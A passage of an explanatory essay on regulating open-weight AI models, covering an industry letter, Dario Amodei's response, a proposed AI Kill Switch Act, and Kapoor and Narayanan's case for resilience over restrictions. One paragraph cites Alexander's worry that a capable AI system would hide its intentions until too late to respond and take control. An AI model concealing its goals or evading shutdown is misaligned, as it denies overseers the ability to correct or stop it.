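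The signatories also want protections to respond to "real and demonstrated harms". That is sensible when people can repair the harm, but it would mean acting too late if the harm could kill thousands the first time it happened.

Anthropic did not sign. In a statement days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026). He also called for stricter controls on chips and action against companies that train models on a rival's outputs at industrial scale. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* quotes him as saying his main fear was authoritarian governments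 building stronger AI than America's.

Alexander thought the statement was ambiguous, because the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If a model that failed Amodei's tests had to stay private, the tests would effectively ban the strongest open models. Like Anthropic, the signatories had money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft rents out servers that can run open models.

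The blogger thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, argues that no law can let anyone publish any open model and also deal with catastrophic risks. His example is the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models in an emergency. Nobody can shut down a model once its weights have been downloaded, so the bill in effect exempts open models. He is right that a law without limits on open models cannot prevent their misuse at the source. But it could still reduce the damage by other means, such as compulsory DNA screening.

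Alexander is neutral on open models. He doubts they will remain legal in the long term, but he sees value in people owning an AI that no company controls, and he would give supporters of open models a chance to show that defenders can cope. He would rather put political effort into reducing the risk of AI taking control, because a capable system would try to hide its intentions until it was too late to respond.

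In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan oppose most restrictions on AI models. They call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it comes before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses the normal democratic process. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. They think restrictions on models would gain only a few months and would have to become steadily harsher to keep working, so a government that began by restricting open models might end up requiring licenses for research.

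Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to spend money on resilience, and they point to fuzzers, programs that find software flaws by trying huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have long been better than people at this and are free to download, yet they became mainly a tool for defenders. The comparison is encouraging, but a fuzzer does not plan a break-in or write an email that deceives an employee. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, that testing models before release could give defenders useful time, and that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI.

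A few months can help, as they did for the defenders in Project Glasswing. But Kapoor and Narayanan also explain why governments may waste them. Protecting hospitals requires money from Congress, cooperation among several agencies, and work by thousands of hospitals, while a president can restrict one company with a single order. They think this is why restrictions appeal to politicians, and they have seen little federal action on resilience so far.
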